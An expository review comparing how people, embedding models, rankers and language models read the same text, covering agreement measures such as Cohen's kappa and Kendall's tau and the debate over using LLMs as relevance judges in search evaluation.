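# When people and machines read the same text differently: search, classification and summarisation

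## Four kinds of reader and how their agreement is measured

Computer programs now read a lot of text on people's behalf. Search engines choose which pages a person sees, filters sort posts and applications into categories, and chat assistants condense long documents into a paragraph. People then act on the results, often without opening the original. A mismatch arises when a program's output treats the text as meaning one thing and a person would have understood it to mean another. Researchers in information retrieval (the study of search), computational linguistics and the psychology of reading all measure these mismatches but use different words for them, so this section starts by defining the terms.

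A *reader* is anything that takes in a text and produces an output that others act on: a person, an embedding model, a ranker or a language model. Calling a machine a reader does not imply that it understands the text. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that a language model has no access to meaning, because it learns only from signs and language users agree on meaning among themselves. Many would dispute that, but measuring agreement between readers does not require settling the question. A reader's *operative meaning* is the meaning its output gives the text, which anyone can observe in the rank, label or summary it produces. *Divergence* is a difference in operative meaning between readers of the same text that is too large to be explained by chance or a reader's own inconsistency.

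An invented sentence, from an imaginary landlord's notice, shows where readings could part:

> Tenants do not have to pay the cleaning fee if they gave notice before 1 March.

It contains a negation ("not") and a condition (everything from "if" onwards). Suppose a tenant gave notice on 10 March and wants to know whether she owes the fee.

### People

When people read, their eyes rest on one word, jump to another, and sometimes jump back. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, used those backward jumps to study sentences that mislead at first, such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". At "was", the reader has to give up the idea that the hiker came across a dog.

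The team tracked the eyes of 368 people and compared them with predictions from language models. Each model supplied a *surprisal* for every word, the negative logarithm of the word's probability in its context, so an unexpected word scores high. The researchers used ordinary sentences to estimate how surprisal affects reading speed and backward eye movements, then applied the same relation to the misleading sentences. The predictions were close when people kept moving forward. People slowed by 17 milliseconds at the critical word, and the nearest model predicted 12. The predictions for rereading were far too low. Backward jumps rose by 92% at the critical word and by 102% at the next one, while no model predicted more than 8% and 21%. People who jumped back from that next word took an extra 584 milliseconds before moving past it, compared with a highest prediction of 29.

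The models were old and small by current standards (GPT-2 and Pythia among them), and their predictions are reading times calculated from word probabilities, which are very different from a chatbot's answers. A newer model would not necessarily do better. Larger models in the study predicted smaller effects, and Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that language models have become worse at predicting human reading as they have become better at predicting the next word. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) takes the opposite view, using fine-tuned models.

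The US National Science Foundation, which helped to fund the eye-tracking work, gives a practical example of this gap in *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*. Developers sometimes test the instructions an AI assistant gives by having a second AI system play the user. If the instructions would confuse a person about whether to drill before or after finding the wall stud, but do not confuse the simulated user, the test misses the fault.

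People also supply what a text leaves out. The essay in Communications of the ACM uses an example from the literary theorist Terry Eagleton, a sign in the London Underground that reads "Dogs must be carried on the escalator". Passengers know that some authority put the sign up, that it refers to this escalator, and that it applies to people who have brought a dog. They therefore don't take it to mean that everyone must carry a dog, although the words alone allow that reading.

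The tenant interprets the landlord's notice in a similar way. She takes "1 March" to mean this year's and probably concludes that she owes the fee, since her own notice came too late. Strictly, the sentence exempts tenants who gave notice early enough and leaves open whether the others owe the fee. A lawyer might insist on this stricter reading, and neither of them would be making a mistake. Researchers call this kind of disagreement between competent people *human label variation*.

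### Embedding models

An *embedding model* turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that the closeness of two vectors can represent how similar the texts are in meaning. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) describes a design that is now old but shows the steps clearly. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a neural network from 2018, then computes a vector for each token that also depends on the surrounding tokens. The program combines these into a single vector, by default by averaging them, in a step called pooling. This vector has the same length for every text. A second text goes through the same network separately, and a formula compares the two vectors.

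The usual formula is *cosine similarity*. For vectors **a** and **b** of *n* numbers each:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}b_i^2}}$$

The numerator grows when both vectors have large values of the same sign in the same positions. The denominator divides out their lengths, so the result depends only on their directions. It runs from -1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same direction). For example, if each text is represented by three numbers instead of the usual hundreds, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give 5 / (√5 × √6), or about 0.91, while (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) give 1/5, or 0.2.

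Cosine is the conventional measure, but some systems supplement or replace it. *FAT ALBERT* (2020), a question-answering system, combines it with measures that compare two sentences letter by letter. *Quantum-inspired Embeddings Projection and Similarity Metrics for Representation Learning* (2025) replaces it with a measure from quantum physics and trains BERT to work with that measure.

Removing "do not" from the landlord's sentence gives "Tenants have to pay the cleaning fee if they gave notice before 1 March." This reverses the rule but keeps fourteen of the sixteen words. Two texts that differ only in such a detail form a *minimal pair*, which researchers use to test search systems. In an average over all the tokens, "do" and "not" contribute two of roughly sixteen terms. They can also change the vectors of neighbouring tokens, so the averages for the two sentences may differ, but averaging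 does not itself ensure that they are far apart.

What could force them apart is training, and here the model's builders decide what "similar" is going to mean. One of the training methods in *Sentence-BERT* uses triplets: an anchor sentence *a*, a sentence *p* that ought to lie near it, and a sentence *n* that ought to lie further off. Training pushes down the quantity

$$\max\left(\lVert s_a-s_p\rVert-\lVert s_a-s_n\rVert+\epsilon,\;0\right)$$

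where *s* is the vector of each sentence and the margin ε is 1. The quantity reaches zero once *p* is nearer to the anchor than *n* is, by at least the margin. Reimers and Gurevych took some of their triplets from Wikipedia, with *a* and *p* from one section of an article and *n* from another section. In one triplet, a sentence about a broadcaster joining a radio drama company in 1988 has to end up closer to a sentence about her gaining media attention in 2012 than to one about her golf. A model that learns from such triplets learns that "near" means "on the same topic". The pair also trained models on about a million sentence pairs with the labels contradiction, entailment and neutral, and that material does give a network some reason to separate a sentence from its denial.

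For the tenant's question, matching by topic may be enough for a first search. The landlord's sentence is relevant to the cleaning fee, so it belongs in the results. But the search could just as easily return a notice from another building with the opposite rule.

### Rankers

A *ranker* orders documents by how well they answer a query. Search systems can rank by cosine alone. The ranker that differs most from an embedding model is a *cross-encoder*, which processes the query and document together. For each document, the program joins the two texts with a marker between them and passes them through the network. At every layer, the network can weigh each word of the query against each word of the document. A small final function turns the result into one number, and the program sorts the documents by that number.

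An embedding model must compute the document's vector before any query arrives. A cross-encoder processes the query and document together, so it can compare "10 March" in the tenant's query with "before 1 March" in the notice, and the mismatch can affect the score. Whether it does depends again on training, which often uses *relevance judgments*, labels for how well a given document answers a given query.

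A score shows little about how a ranker interpreted a document, because it combines whether the document is on topic, whether it contains an answer and whether that answer fits this person's case. A ranker could place the landlord's sentence first because it mentions the fee, notice and March. It could also rank that sentence below a page from another landlord that states "No tenant pays a cleaning fee", which looks like a more direct answer. Either way, the output contains no "yes" or "no", so an observer has to infer the operative meaning from the order of the results.

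These machines differ more in how they use the network than in the network itself. Reimers and Gurevych built their embedding model from BERT, which other researchers were already using as a cross-encoder.

### Language models

A *language model* takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The Communications of the ACM essay calls the result a "plausibility machine". Developers train the model further, including on feedback from people, and many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but they still produce their output one token at a time.

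To get a label from a language model, a developer writes a prompt containing the instruction, the permitted labels, the document and, for search, the query. The model then generates the label as the next token or two. It generates a summary the same way, but without a fixed set of answers. Because the summary has to be shorter than the source, the model leaves things out, and each omission amounts to a decision about what the text mainly says.

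Both tasks can go wrong on the landlord's sentence. If the instruction asks whether tenants have to pay the cleaning fee, yes or no, the sentence supports neither label without a qualification. A model that returns "no" is right about the early tenants but wrong about the one who is asking. A person forced to choose would have the same difficulty. If the model instead writes the summary "Tenants do not have to pay the cleaning fee", all of those words appear in the notice in that order, but the tenant who relies on them will be charged a fee she didn't expect.

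### Readers in a chain

Computing time is the main reason these machines work in sequence. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences with a cross-encoder takes n(n − 1)/2 = 49,995,000 runs of the network, which took about 65 hours on the hardware Reimers and Gurevych had in 2019. Computing 10,000 embeddings took them about 5 seconds, and comparing the embeddings by cosine similarity took about a hundredth of a second more. They estimated that matching one new question against the 40 million on Quora would take over 50 hours with a cross-encoder, while searching an index of stored embeddings takes a few milliseconds. Faster chips reduce all these times, but a cross-encoder still has to run once for every document it scores, for every query.

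So builders put the reader that needs the least computation first. In an invented but typical arrangement, an embedding model picks 100 passages out of a million, a ranker reorders those and keeps five, a language model writes one paragraph from the five, and the tenant reads the paragraph. Each reader receives only what the previous one passed on, so it can discard a passage that was wrongly included but cannot restore one that was left out. The ranker cannot score the landlord's notice if the embedding model missed it, and if the language model drops the "if" clause, nothing on the tenant's screen will show her that it is missing.

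The person at the end of the chain therefore reads the summary. Comparing her conclusion with that of a neighbour who read the notice itself measures the combined effect of all the stages in between. To find out which stage caused a difference, a researcher has to give each stage and a person the same original text, and compare their outputs one stage at a time.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest comparison gives two readers the same texts and the same set of labels and counts how often they match. This is *item-level agreement*. Raw counts flatter, because two readers who label at random will also match some of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for that:

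$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matches and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Say that a person and a machine each label 100 texts as relevant or not relevant to a query, with these invented results:

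| | Machine: relevant | Machine: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: relevant | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Human: not relevant | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They match on 25 + 50 texts, so *p*<sub>o</sub> is 0.75. The person labels 30% of the texts "relevant" and the machine labels 45% "relevant". If they labelled independently at those rates, they would agree on "relevant" for 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of the texts and on "not relevant" for 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.135 + 0.385 = 0.52. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.48.

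Kappa does not show which way the 25 mismatches run, but the table does. In 20 of them the machine called a text relevant and the person did not, and in the other 5 it was the other way round. The machine is *overrating*, that is, giving texts a higher relevance label than the human assessor gave them. If the 20 and the 5 were swapped, so that the machine became the stricter reader, kappa would stay exactly the same. If the mismatches were split almost evenly, 13 and 12, it would barely change, to 0.47.

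Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose each reader marks 5 texts in 100 as relevant, and 2 of those texts are the same. The readers match on 94 of the 100 texts, but they would match on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.37. Relevant documents are rare in most searches, so a low kappa often appears alongside a high percentage agreement.

A convention from 1977 calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but the statisticians who proposed it offered no evidence for the cut-offs. It is better to compare a kappa with the *human baseline*, which is how much two people agree with each other on the same texts and the same measure. A kappa of 0.48 between person and machine is unremarkable if two people reach only 0.50, but it needs explaining if they reach 0.80.

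### Kendall's tau

People who build search engines often care less about single texts than about which of several systems is better. They average the labels of the documents each system returns, over many queries, and put the systems in order. *System-level agreement* is agreement on that order; papers from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US government, call it "run-level". The usual measure is *Kendall's tau*, which looks at every possible pair of systems:

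$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

*C* is the number of pairs that both readers put in the same order, *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, and *n* is the number of systems. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for reversed ones. Variants of the formula handle ties. If human labels rank five systems A, B, C, D, E and machine labels rank them A, C, B, D, E, the two rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Swapping the best two systems or the worst two would also give 0.8, though a buyer would mind the first swap far more.

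A machine can have a low kappa and a high tau. If it labels texts as more relevant than the human assessor does, and this raises every system's average by the same amount, the order of the systems does not change and tau is 1, no matter how many individual texts the two labelled differently.

### Invention and inconsistency

Some bad outputs contain invented content rather than a divergent reading. For example, a summary of the landlord's notice might read "Tenants who gave notice before 1 March do not have to pay the cleaning fee and will get their deposit back within 14 days." The notice doesn't mention deposits, so the model has invented that claim. The remedy is to check the output for claims that have no counterpart in the source. The summary that dropped the condition would pass a crude version of that check, since all of its words come from the source. The border between invention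 and divergence is not perfectly sharp. "All tenants are exempt" adds the word "all", but it is recognisably a reading of the landlord's sentence, so it makes more sense to count it as divergence.

Comparing readings also requires a common text. The Communications of the ACM essay distinguishes between a summary that a language model makes of articles returned by a web search and an answer it generates from its prompt alone, though the two look alike on a screen. A person can read the summarised articles and see whether she would have taken the same thing from them, but an answer generated from the prompt alone gives her no articles to read.

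Inconsistency is harder to separate from divergence, because both produce mismatches in the same table. People change their labels on a second look. A language model can return different labels for the same text on different runs, because the program usually draws each token at random from the likely candidates. Embedding models and rankers mostly return the same numbers for the same input, though those numbers can still be wrong.

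Having each reader judge the same texts again helps separate steady differences in reading from noise. If a language model is asked ten times whether the tenant who gave notice on 10 March has to pay, and answers "yes" five times and "no" five times, it has no settled reading to compare with a person's. If it answers "no" all ten times and people steadily answer "yes", the readings diverge. Over a whole set of texts, a researcher can compute each reader's kappa with itself. A model that reaches only 0.50 with its own earlier labels cannot be expected to agree much better with a person's, and a good part of any shortfall may then be noise. Taking the majority answer over several runs would reduce that noise but would not correct a steady misreading.

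## The case for letting machines read in place of people

A search company cannot ask every searcher which results helped, so it pays other people to guess. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) build their case on that fact in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*. All four work at Microsoft, which runs Bing. They reserve the word "gold" for labels from the person who actually had the question, because anyone else may misunderstand what that person wanted. Extra labels help when the hired labellers are careless, since careless errors tend to cancel out, but not when a whole group of labellers misunderstands searchers in the same way. For example, some people type a query only to get to a particular website, and labellers who miss this won't give a search engine credit for returning the site, however many of them are hired.

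A machine that takes over the labelling therefore replaces one stand-in for the searcher with another, and it would be odd to demand that it match the old one perfectly. On this view, the fair test is whether the machine agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. People do not agree very closely. From older data, Thomas and colleagues calculate a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors who judged the same documents. They also cite an experiment in which assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their first label only 52% of the time. If a machine can do as well as that, the choice depends on cost and speed, and the machine is much cheaper and faster. Some judges and legal scholars have applied similar reasoning to law, proposing to ask language models what a word in a contract or statute ordinarily means.

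### ChatGPT against paid crowd workers

*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reports an early test on 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media companies moderate content. Trained students had labelled the texts. The researchers gave the students' written instructions to ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5-turbo model of spring 2023) and to workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The tasks ranged from simple ones, such as deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation, to hard ones, such as choosing which of fourteen policy frames a text used.

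On average across the tasks, ChatGPT matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the MTurk workers did. Each ChatGPT label cost less than 0.3 cents, roughly a thirtieth of the MTurk price. ChatGPT was also more consistent: two runs gave the same label 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two MTurk workers. Agreement between runs rose to 97% when the researchers reduced the randomness in how ChatGPT picks each token.

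The consistency result is weaker than it looks. The human figures compare two different people, but ChatGPT's compare one model with itself, which is more like asking one student twice. A model that misread a sentence the same way every time would score 100%. The accuracy figures also leave out every text on which the two students disagreed, and those are the texts most open to reasonable disagreement. Even on the rest, ChatGPT's accuracy at sorting texts into relevant and irrelevant ranged from 83% on tweets by members of the US Congress down to 59% on content moderation tweets from 2023, when tossing a coin would give about 50%. The study is therefore good evidence that a cheap model beat cheap crowd labour in 2023, but much weaker evidence on whether the model could replace a trained student.

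### GPT-4 at Bing

In a harder test, Thomas and colleagues compared labels from an in-house version of GPT-4 with those of assessors in a 2004 TREC evaluation. The assessors had labelled documents against their own descriptions of what they wanted, so their labels are close to a gold standard. The model labelled 3,000 of the same query-document pairs. The team switched five optional parts of the prompt on and off, and across the 32 resulting prompts, kappa with the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking the model to score the page's match to the topic and its trustworthiness before giving an overall label helped most, raising kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling it that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa slightly.

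The team concluded that language models "are already at human quality for this collection and for some prompts", which is probably a little generous. Kappa depends on how common each label is. The sample held equal numbers of highly relevant, relevant and irrelevant documents, whereas under 6% of the labelled documents in the full collection were relevant. A kappa of 0.64 on this sample is therefore not quite comparable with the 0.52 between two groups of people on other documents.

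Bing's own data avoids this problem. By 2023 Bing had about 2.5 million pairs of search results in which a real searcher had marked one as better. A labeller, human or machine, scores well by preferring the same result as the searcher. The table compares each group with Bing's typical crowd workers.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Labels per unit of time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 |
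| Best crowd workers | +19% | 1/15 | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 1/100 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 10 | 1/20 |

At Bing, the model predicts what searchers wanted better than every group of people asked to judge on their behalf, at 1/160 of the cost of using employees. When the team retrained parts of Bing's ranker on the model's labels and changed nothing else, relevance improved as much as it normally does in six months. This is the best evidence for letting machines read in place of people, because the labels are tested against the searchers they are supposed to represent. Outsiders can't check it, however, because the best prompt came from private experiments and the published figures are relative to a baseline that Microsoft did not disclose.

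### GPT-4o in place of TREC assessors

*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt Bing's method as an open-source tool. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) then ran the tool with GPT-4o during that year's TREC. The Bing experiment had used labels from 2004, which had been public for years and might have been in GPT-4's training data. The live setting removed that worry.

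Nineteen teams entered 77 runs, each consisting of one system's ranked results for every query. GPT-4o labelled passages for all 301 queries on a scale from 0 ("nothing to do with the query") to 3 ("dedicated to the query"). For 27 of those queries, assessors at NIST, the US standards agency that organises TREC, also labelled the passages without machine help. On these 27, the 77 runs ranked in nearly the same order under human and machine labels. Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.890 on a measure of the top 20 results and 0.944 on the same measure for the top 100. Thomas and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which labels from different human assessors gave a tau of 0.94. That study used other data and only 33 runs, but it suggests that GPT-4o came close to the best agreement anyone could expect.

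Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the machine's labels "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". That conclusion covers only run-level effectiveness. When they ranked the runs on one query at a time, the average tau on the top 20 results fell to 0.553.

They also tested having people and the machine share the work. For one group of queries, GPT-4o first discarded the passages it labelled 0. For another, the assessors saw its labels and could change them. Neither arrangement produced system rankings noticeably closer to those from unaided assessors than GPT-4o produced alone. If that holds up, paying people to check the machine's labels adds little, at least when the goal is to rank systems. The comparison is rough, though, because each group of assessors worked on different queries.

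GPT-4o tended to overrate passages. It gave the top label to 384 that the unaided assessors put one step lower, compared with 263 that both put at the top. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, it gave full marks to a page on recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor marked as not relevant. For a query about the Roman general Marius, it gave full marks to a page of riddling clues that describe him without naming him. The assessor marked that page as not relevant too, though GPT-4o's reading was arguably better. The researchers side fully with GPT-4o in another case, where the query asked why cancer rates are higher on "the east coast" and the assessor gave the top label to a document about people of Eastern European descent.

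This tendency may not be inherent to the method. In the Bing experiment, GPT-4 with the best prompt was stricter than the assessors, labelling 44% of the documents not relevant compared with their 33%. The UMBRELA prompt is derived from that prompt.

### People against embedding models

Embedding models have their own standard set of tests, called MTEB, which for years had no human scores to go with it. A model that scored 85 on one of its tasks might have been doing better or worse than a person would. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *HUME*, filled part of that gap. They took 16 MTEB datasets, which made 26 combinations of dataset and language across English, Arabic, Russian, Danish and Norwegian, and had people and 13 embedding models do the same items. There were four kinds of task:

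- putting documents in order of relevance to a query (reranking)
- assigning texts to fixed categories (classification)
- sorting texts into groups (clustering)
- rating how similar two sentences are in meaning

Each score measures how closely the output matches the dataset's existing labels, with a maximum of 100.

People averaged 77.6 and the best model 80.1, which put people fourth of fourteen. The exact rank is not very reliable, because the models in second, third and fifth place scored 78.3, 78.2 and 77.5, and each task had only 20 to 50 items or queries. It is safer to say that people and the best embedding models did about equally well on average, and that the weakest model, at 61.9, did much worse.

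In English, people did not beat the best model on any dataset. But in Arabic they scored 67.5 on sentence similarity, against 40.9 for the best model, and 95.0 against 77.5 on judging whether a text is positive or negative. They also led on that second task in Russian (92.5 to 81.2) and Norwegian (85.0 to 75.0). These figures therefore support using embedding models in place of readers mainly in English.

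El Assadi and colleagues doubt some of the models' wins over people. On a dataset that asks which emotion a short text expresses, people scored 45.8 and the best model 75.4. (The paper's prose gives 87.1, but that is the same model's average over four English classification tasks.) The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.39 with each other, and some of the dataset's labels look plainly wrong. One text, by someone who feels cheated because they support the family while their partner plays games for hours, is labelled "joy". No careful reader would choose that label, but a model that has learned the dataset's labelling habits from its training data might, and it would score a point for doing so. The researchers give the same explanation for the results on grouping academic papers by subject, where people scored 49.2 and the best model 84.6. The two annotators' groupings matched no better than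 chance. Many of the papers fit two or three subjects equally well, so the model's lead may come from picking the one the dataset's makers happened to use.

That explanation is plausible for those two datasets, but nobody has shown that the winning models learned those habits, since developers often don't disclose their training data. It also doesn't cover reranking, where the annotators agreed well, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.85, and the best model still beat them by 96.4 to 87.2 in English. Some of this lead could come from the format, because people marked each document as relevant or not, while a model gives every document its own score and can put the better of two doubtful documents first. Even so, reranking is the result that defenders of machine reading should cite.

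The team also gave nine language models the same instructions as the human annotators. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025 or earlier. The team excluded clustering because the models did not produce usable groupings, which left 19 combinations of dataset and language.

| Task | People | Best language model | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 79.1 | 78.9 (GPT-5) | 80.3 |
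| Reranking | 88.3 | 78.0 (Mistral Small) | 94.8 |
| Sentence similarity | 76.5 | 75.0 (Mistral Small) | 77.1 |

The best language model overall, GPT-4.1-mini, averaged 76.1, compared with 81.2 for people. Most of the shortfall came from reranking, where people agree with each other most. El Assadi and colleagues therefore recommend that language models "augment rather than replace" human annotators.

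Their human baseline is limited, however. Two people annotated the English tasks and one person annotated each of the others, so the Arabic lead on sentence similarity is based on one annotator and at most 50 sentence pairs. The annotators were all co-authors of the paper, men aged 20 to 35 who work in language technology. They did not see the correct labels or the models' answers, but they knew the study's purpose. They had no special training in the tasks, and experts might well have scored higher.

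### Results from 2026

*A Large-Scale Study* had no second human assessor, so it could not apply this view's own test, which is whether a machine agrees with a person as well as another person does. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) applies that test, but to searches that match photographs with sentences rather than to text alone. Three people labelled 4,000 results as correct or incorrect. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, reached a kappa of 0.57 to 0.61 with each of them, and they reached 0.64 to 0.68 with each other. By this measure, o3 is almost as good a substitute for one annotator as another annotator would be. GPT-4o, released about a year before o3, reached only 0.46 against the majority vote of the three, even though a majority is easier to agree with than a single person. That much improvement in a year is a decent reason to expect the remaining gap to close.

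The cost argument has also grown stronger. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used openly available rankers to assign relevant-or-not labels for five TREC collections from 2019 to 2023. UMBRELA with GPT-4o agreed with the human assessors at kappas of 0.42 to 0.50. Rank1-7B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, equalled it on one collection, was slightly ahead on another and somewhat behind on the other three. Neither paper tests a model released in 2026, so they leave open whether current models have caught up with the human baseline.

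### What the view concedes

Defenders of machine reading admit that its results depend on prompt wording that shouldn't matter. Thomas and colleagues rewrote their best prompt in 42 ways that a person would take to mean much the same thing, and agreement with the human assessors (kappa) ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. They couldn't tell which versions would do well just by reading them. Only comparing each version's labels with human ones can show that, so people must label some of the texts before a machine can label the rest.

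Bing also has trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's output every week, and staff investigate if the pattern of disagreement changes. Staff side with the model about as often as with the assessors. Thomas and colleagues add that web search is in some ways an easy case, because the model learned from web text, and that their test queries came with clear descriptions of what the searcher wanted. They expect the labels to be less accurate without those descriptions.

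They also concede that a search engine tuned to a model's labels may come to match the model's judgements while serving searchers less well, and that such labels may favour rankers built from language models. Meng and colleagues have since measured a strong bias of this kind. The rankers they used as judges gave their own results the highest ratings, followed by results from rankers in the same family.

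As models improve, they still need to be checked against human labels, and a good set of labels becomes harder to build. Bing has had to assemble harder sets of searcher labels over time, with finer distinctions, because the old sets were becoming too easy for its models. Thomas and colleagues note that public test collections have no equivalent way to keep up.

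## The case for keeping a human reference

In early 2023, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel the results of a 2021 TREC evaluation. The machine labels ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the human ones, with a Kendall's tau of 0.86. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), the group still advised against giving up human assessors. Their main concern was that language models are not people. After GPT-4o reached 0.89 at TREC 2024, two members of the group, Clarke and Dietz, argued in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024) that the new figure was no stronger evidence than the old one.

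On this view, a language model that labels documents (researchers call it a *judge*) may inform human judgement but not replace it. It can catch an assessor's mistakes or identify which systems are worth testing properly. People must provide the labels used to decide whether a search system works, because search is meant to serve people.

Someone who cares mainly about cost could shrug at that principle, so its defenders add three practical arguments:

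- A judge's errors lean one way, so they do not average out.
- A judge cannot give full credit to a system that reads better than it does.
- Once developers build systems to score well with the judge, its scores stop measuring what people want.

### Errors that do not average out

Suppose a judge compares systems A and B over *n* queries. The difference it measures is roughly

$$\hat{d} = d + (b_A - b_B) + \text{noise}$$

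where *d* is the difference people would find, and *b*<sub>A</sub> and *b*<sub>B</sub> are the amounts by which the judge overrates each system. The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The bias term stays the same size however many queries there are.

LLM judges give inflated scores, and *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and Zuccon, 2026) describes this as a system-wide bias rather than random fluctuation. But if judges overrate all systems equally, comparisons between those systems are unaffected, so the case for keeping a human reference needs evidence that judges favour some systems over others.

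Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, went looking for it. They work at Google DeepMind, and their starting point is that a language model may now help write a web page, rank it, and grade the ranking. They took 97 queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 evaluations, ran a keyword search for each, and had seven rankers built on language models reorder the top 100 passages. For comparison they made "oracle" orderings directly from the human assessors' labels. One was perfect and the others had deliberate damage, such as swapping the two best passages with the two worst. Gemini models from 2023 and 2024 then judged all the orderings, using the UMBRELA prompt. These are some of the scores for the 2019 queries, on a scale that tops out at 1:

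| Ordering | Scored with human labels | Scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Weakest language-model ranker | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Strongest language-model ranker | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Oracle, two best swapped with two worst | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven language-model rankers above the perfect oracle in both 2019 and 2020. Its tau with the human labels was only 0.08 for 2019 and 0.14 for 2020 over all fourteen orderings, compared with 0.60 and 0.87 over the six oracles alone. The judge therefore tracked differences in quality reasonably well among the oracles, but not when machine-made rankings were included.

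The test is somewhat biased because the oracles are built from the same human labels that then score them. This inflates the oracles' human scores, much as the rankers' machine scores may be inflated. A second group of assessors would also have given the perfect oracle a lower score. They would have had to disagree a lot with the first group to score all seven rankers above it, but the study had no second group to check this.

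Balog and colleagues found no sign that the judge's labels are biased towards machine-written text. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled both versions. The rewrites received slightly more low labels than the originals. Putting rewritten passages into the perfect oracle's lists barely changed its score, from 0.883 to 0.868 for 2019 and from 0.818 to 0.825 for 2020. The test used only one pair of models, and people wrote the original passages, so the judge could still be biased towards text that a model wrote from scratch.

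Models that judge between two chatbot answers seem to favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of openly available models. After correcting for answer quality, it found that judges preferred their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did.

The usual reply is to take the judge from a different model family. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for evaluating reports automatically, does this with Claude on one side and Llama on the other. This should address the bias that Awuni and colleagues measured, but not preferences that several families share. Six of the seven rankers that Gemini overrated were built on T5 and FLAN models rather than Gemini, though all of these come from Google. Meng and colleagues found something similar when they used rankers as judges. Judges from two older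 families, monoT5 and RankLLaMA, each rated their own family highest and the other second. They rated Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, much lower, sometimes close to plain keyword search. Human labels also put Rank1 below RankLLaMA, but well above keyword search.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the defence on recent models, using chatbot answers instead of search results. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google re-judged 4,000 comparisons on which users had already voted. Tau between each judge's ranking of nine chatbots and the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Of the 23 pairs of chatbots for which human votes gave a clear winner, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each got 22 right. Both made the same mistake, so requiring them to agree did not improve the results. GPT-6 Luna reached a conclusion on 14 pairs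 and was right on 7. Requiring a second judge to agree with it removed most of its errors but left a conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairs.

Adding a judge from a second provider therefore helps when one judge is bad, but leaves many comparisons undecided. Without human votes, though, a developer who sees two judges agree can't tell whether the second one has helped. A judge's provider also doesn't reliably predict its bias. Three of the five judges favoured their own company's chatbots, Haiku marked its own company's down, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's.

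### The ceiling

Ian Soboroff of NIST co-authored the TREC study which concluded that machine labels can replace human ones when ranking search systems. Writing for himself in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) argues the opposite. He claims that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, because a ranker and a judge both predict which documents are relevant. An evaluation treats one set of predictions as correct and scores the others against it. If a model were the best available judge of relevance, developers would use it as the search engine.

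A ranking gets the top score by putting every document marked relevant in the key ahead of all the others, so a system that disagrees with the key loses points even where the key is wrong. Suppose a tenant who gave notice on 10 March runs a search, and a judge overlooks dates and gives full marks to a page about tenants who gave notice before 1 March. A ranker that takes the date into account and moves the page down loses points. Soboroff expects new models to look worse than the old model that produced the key in exactly the cases where they have improved on it.

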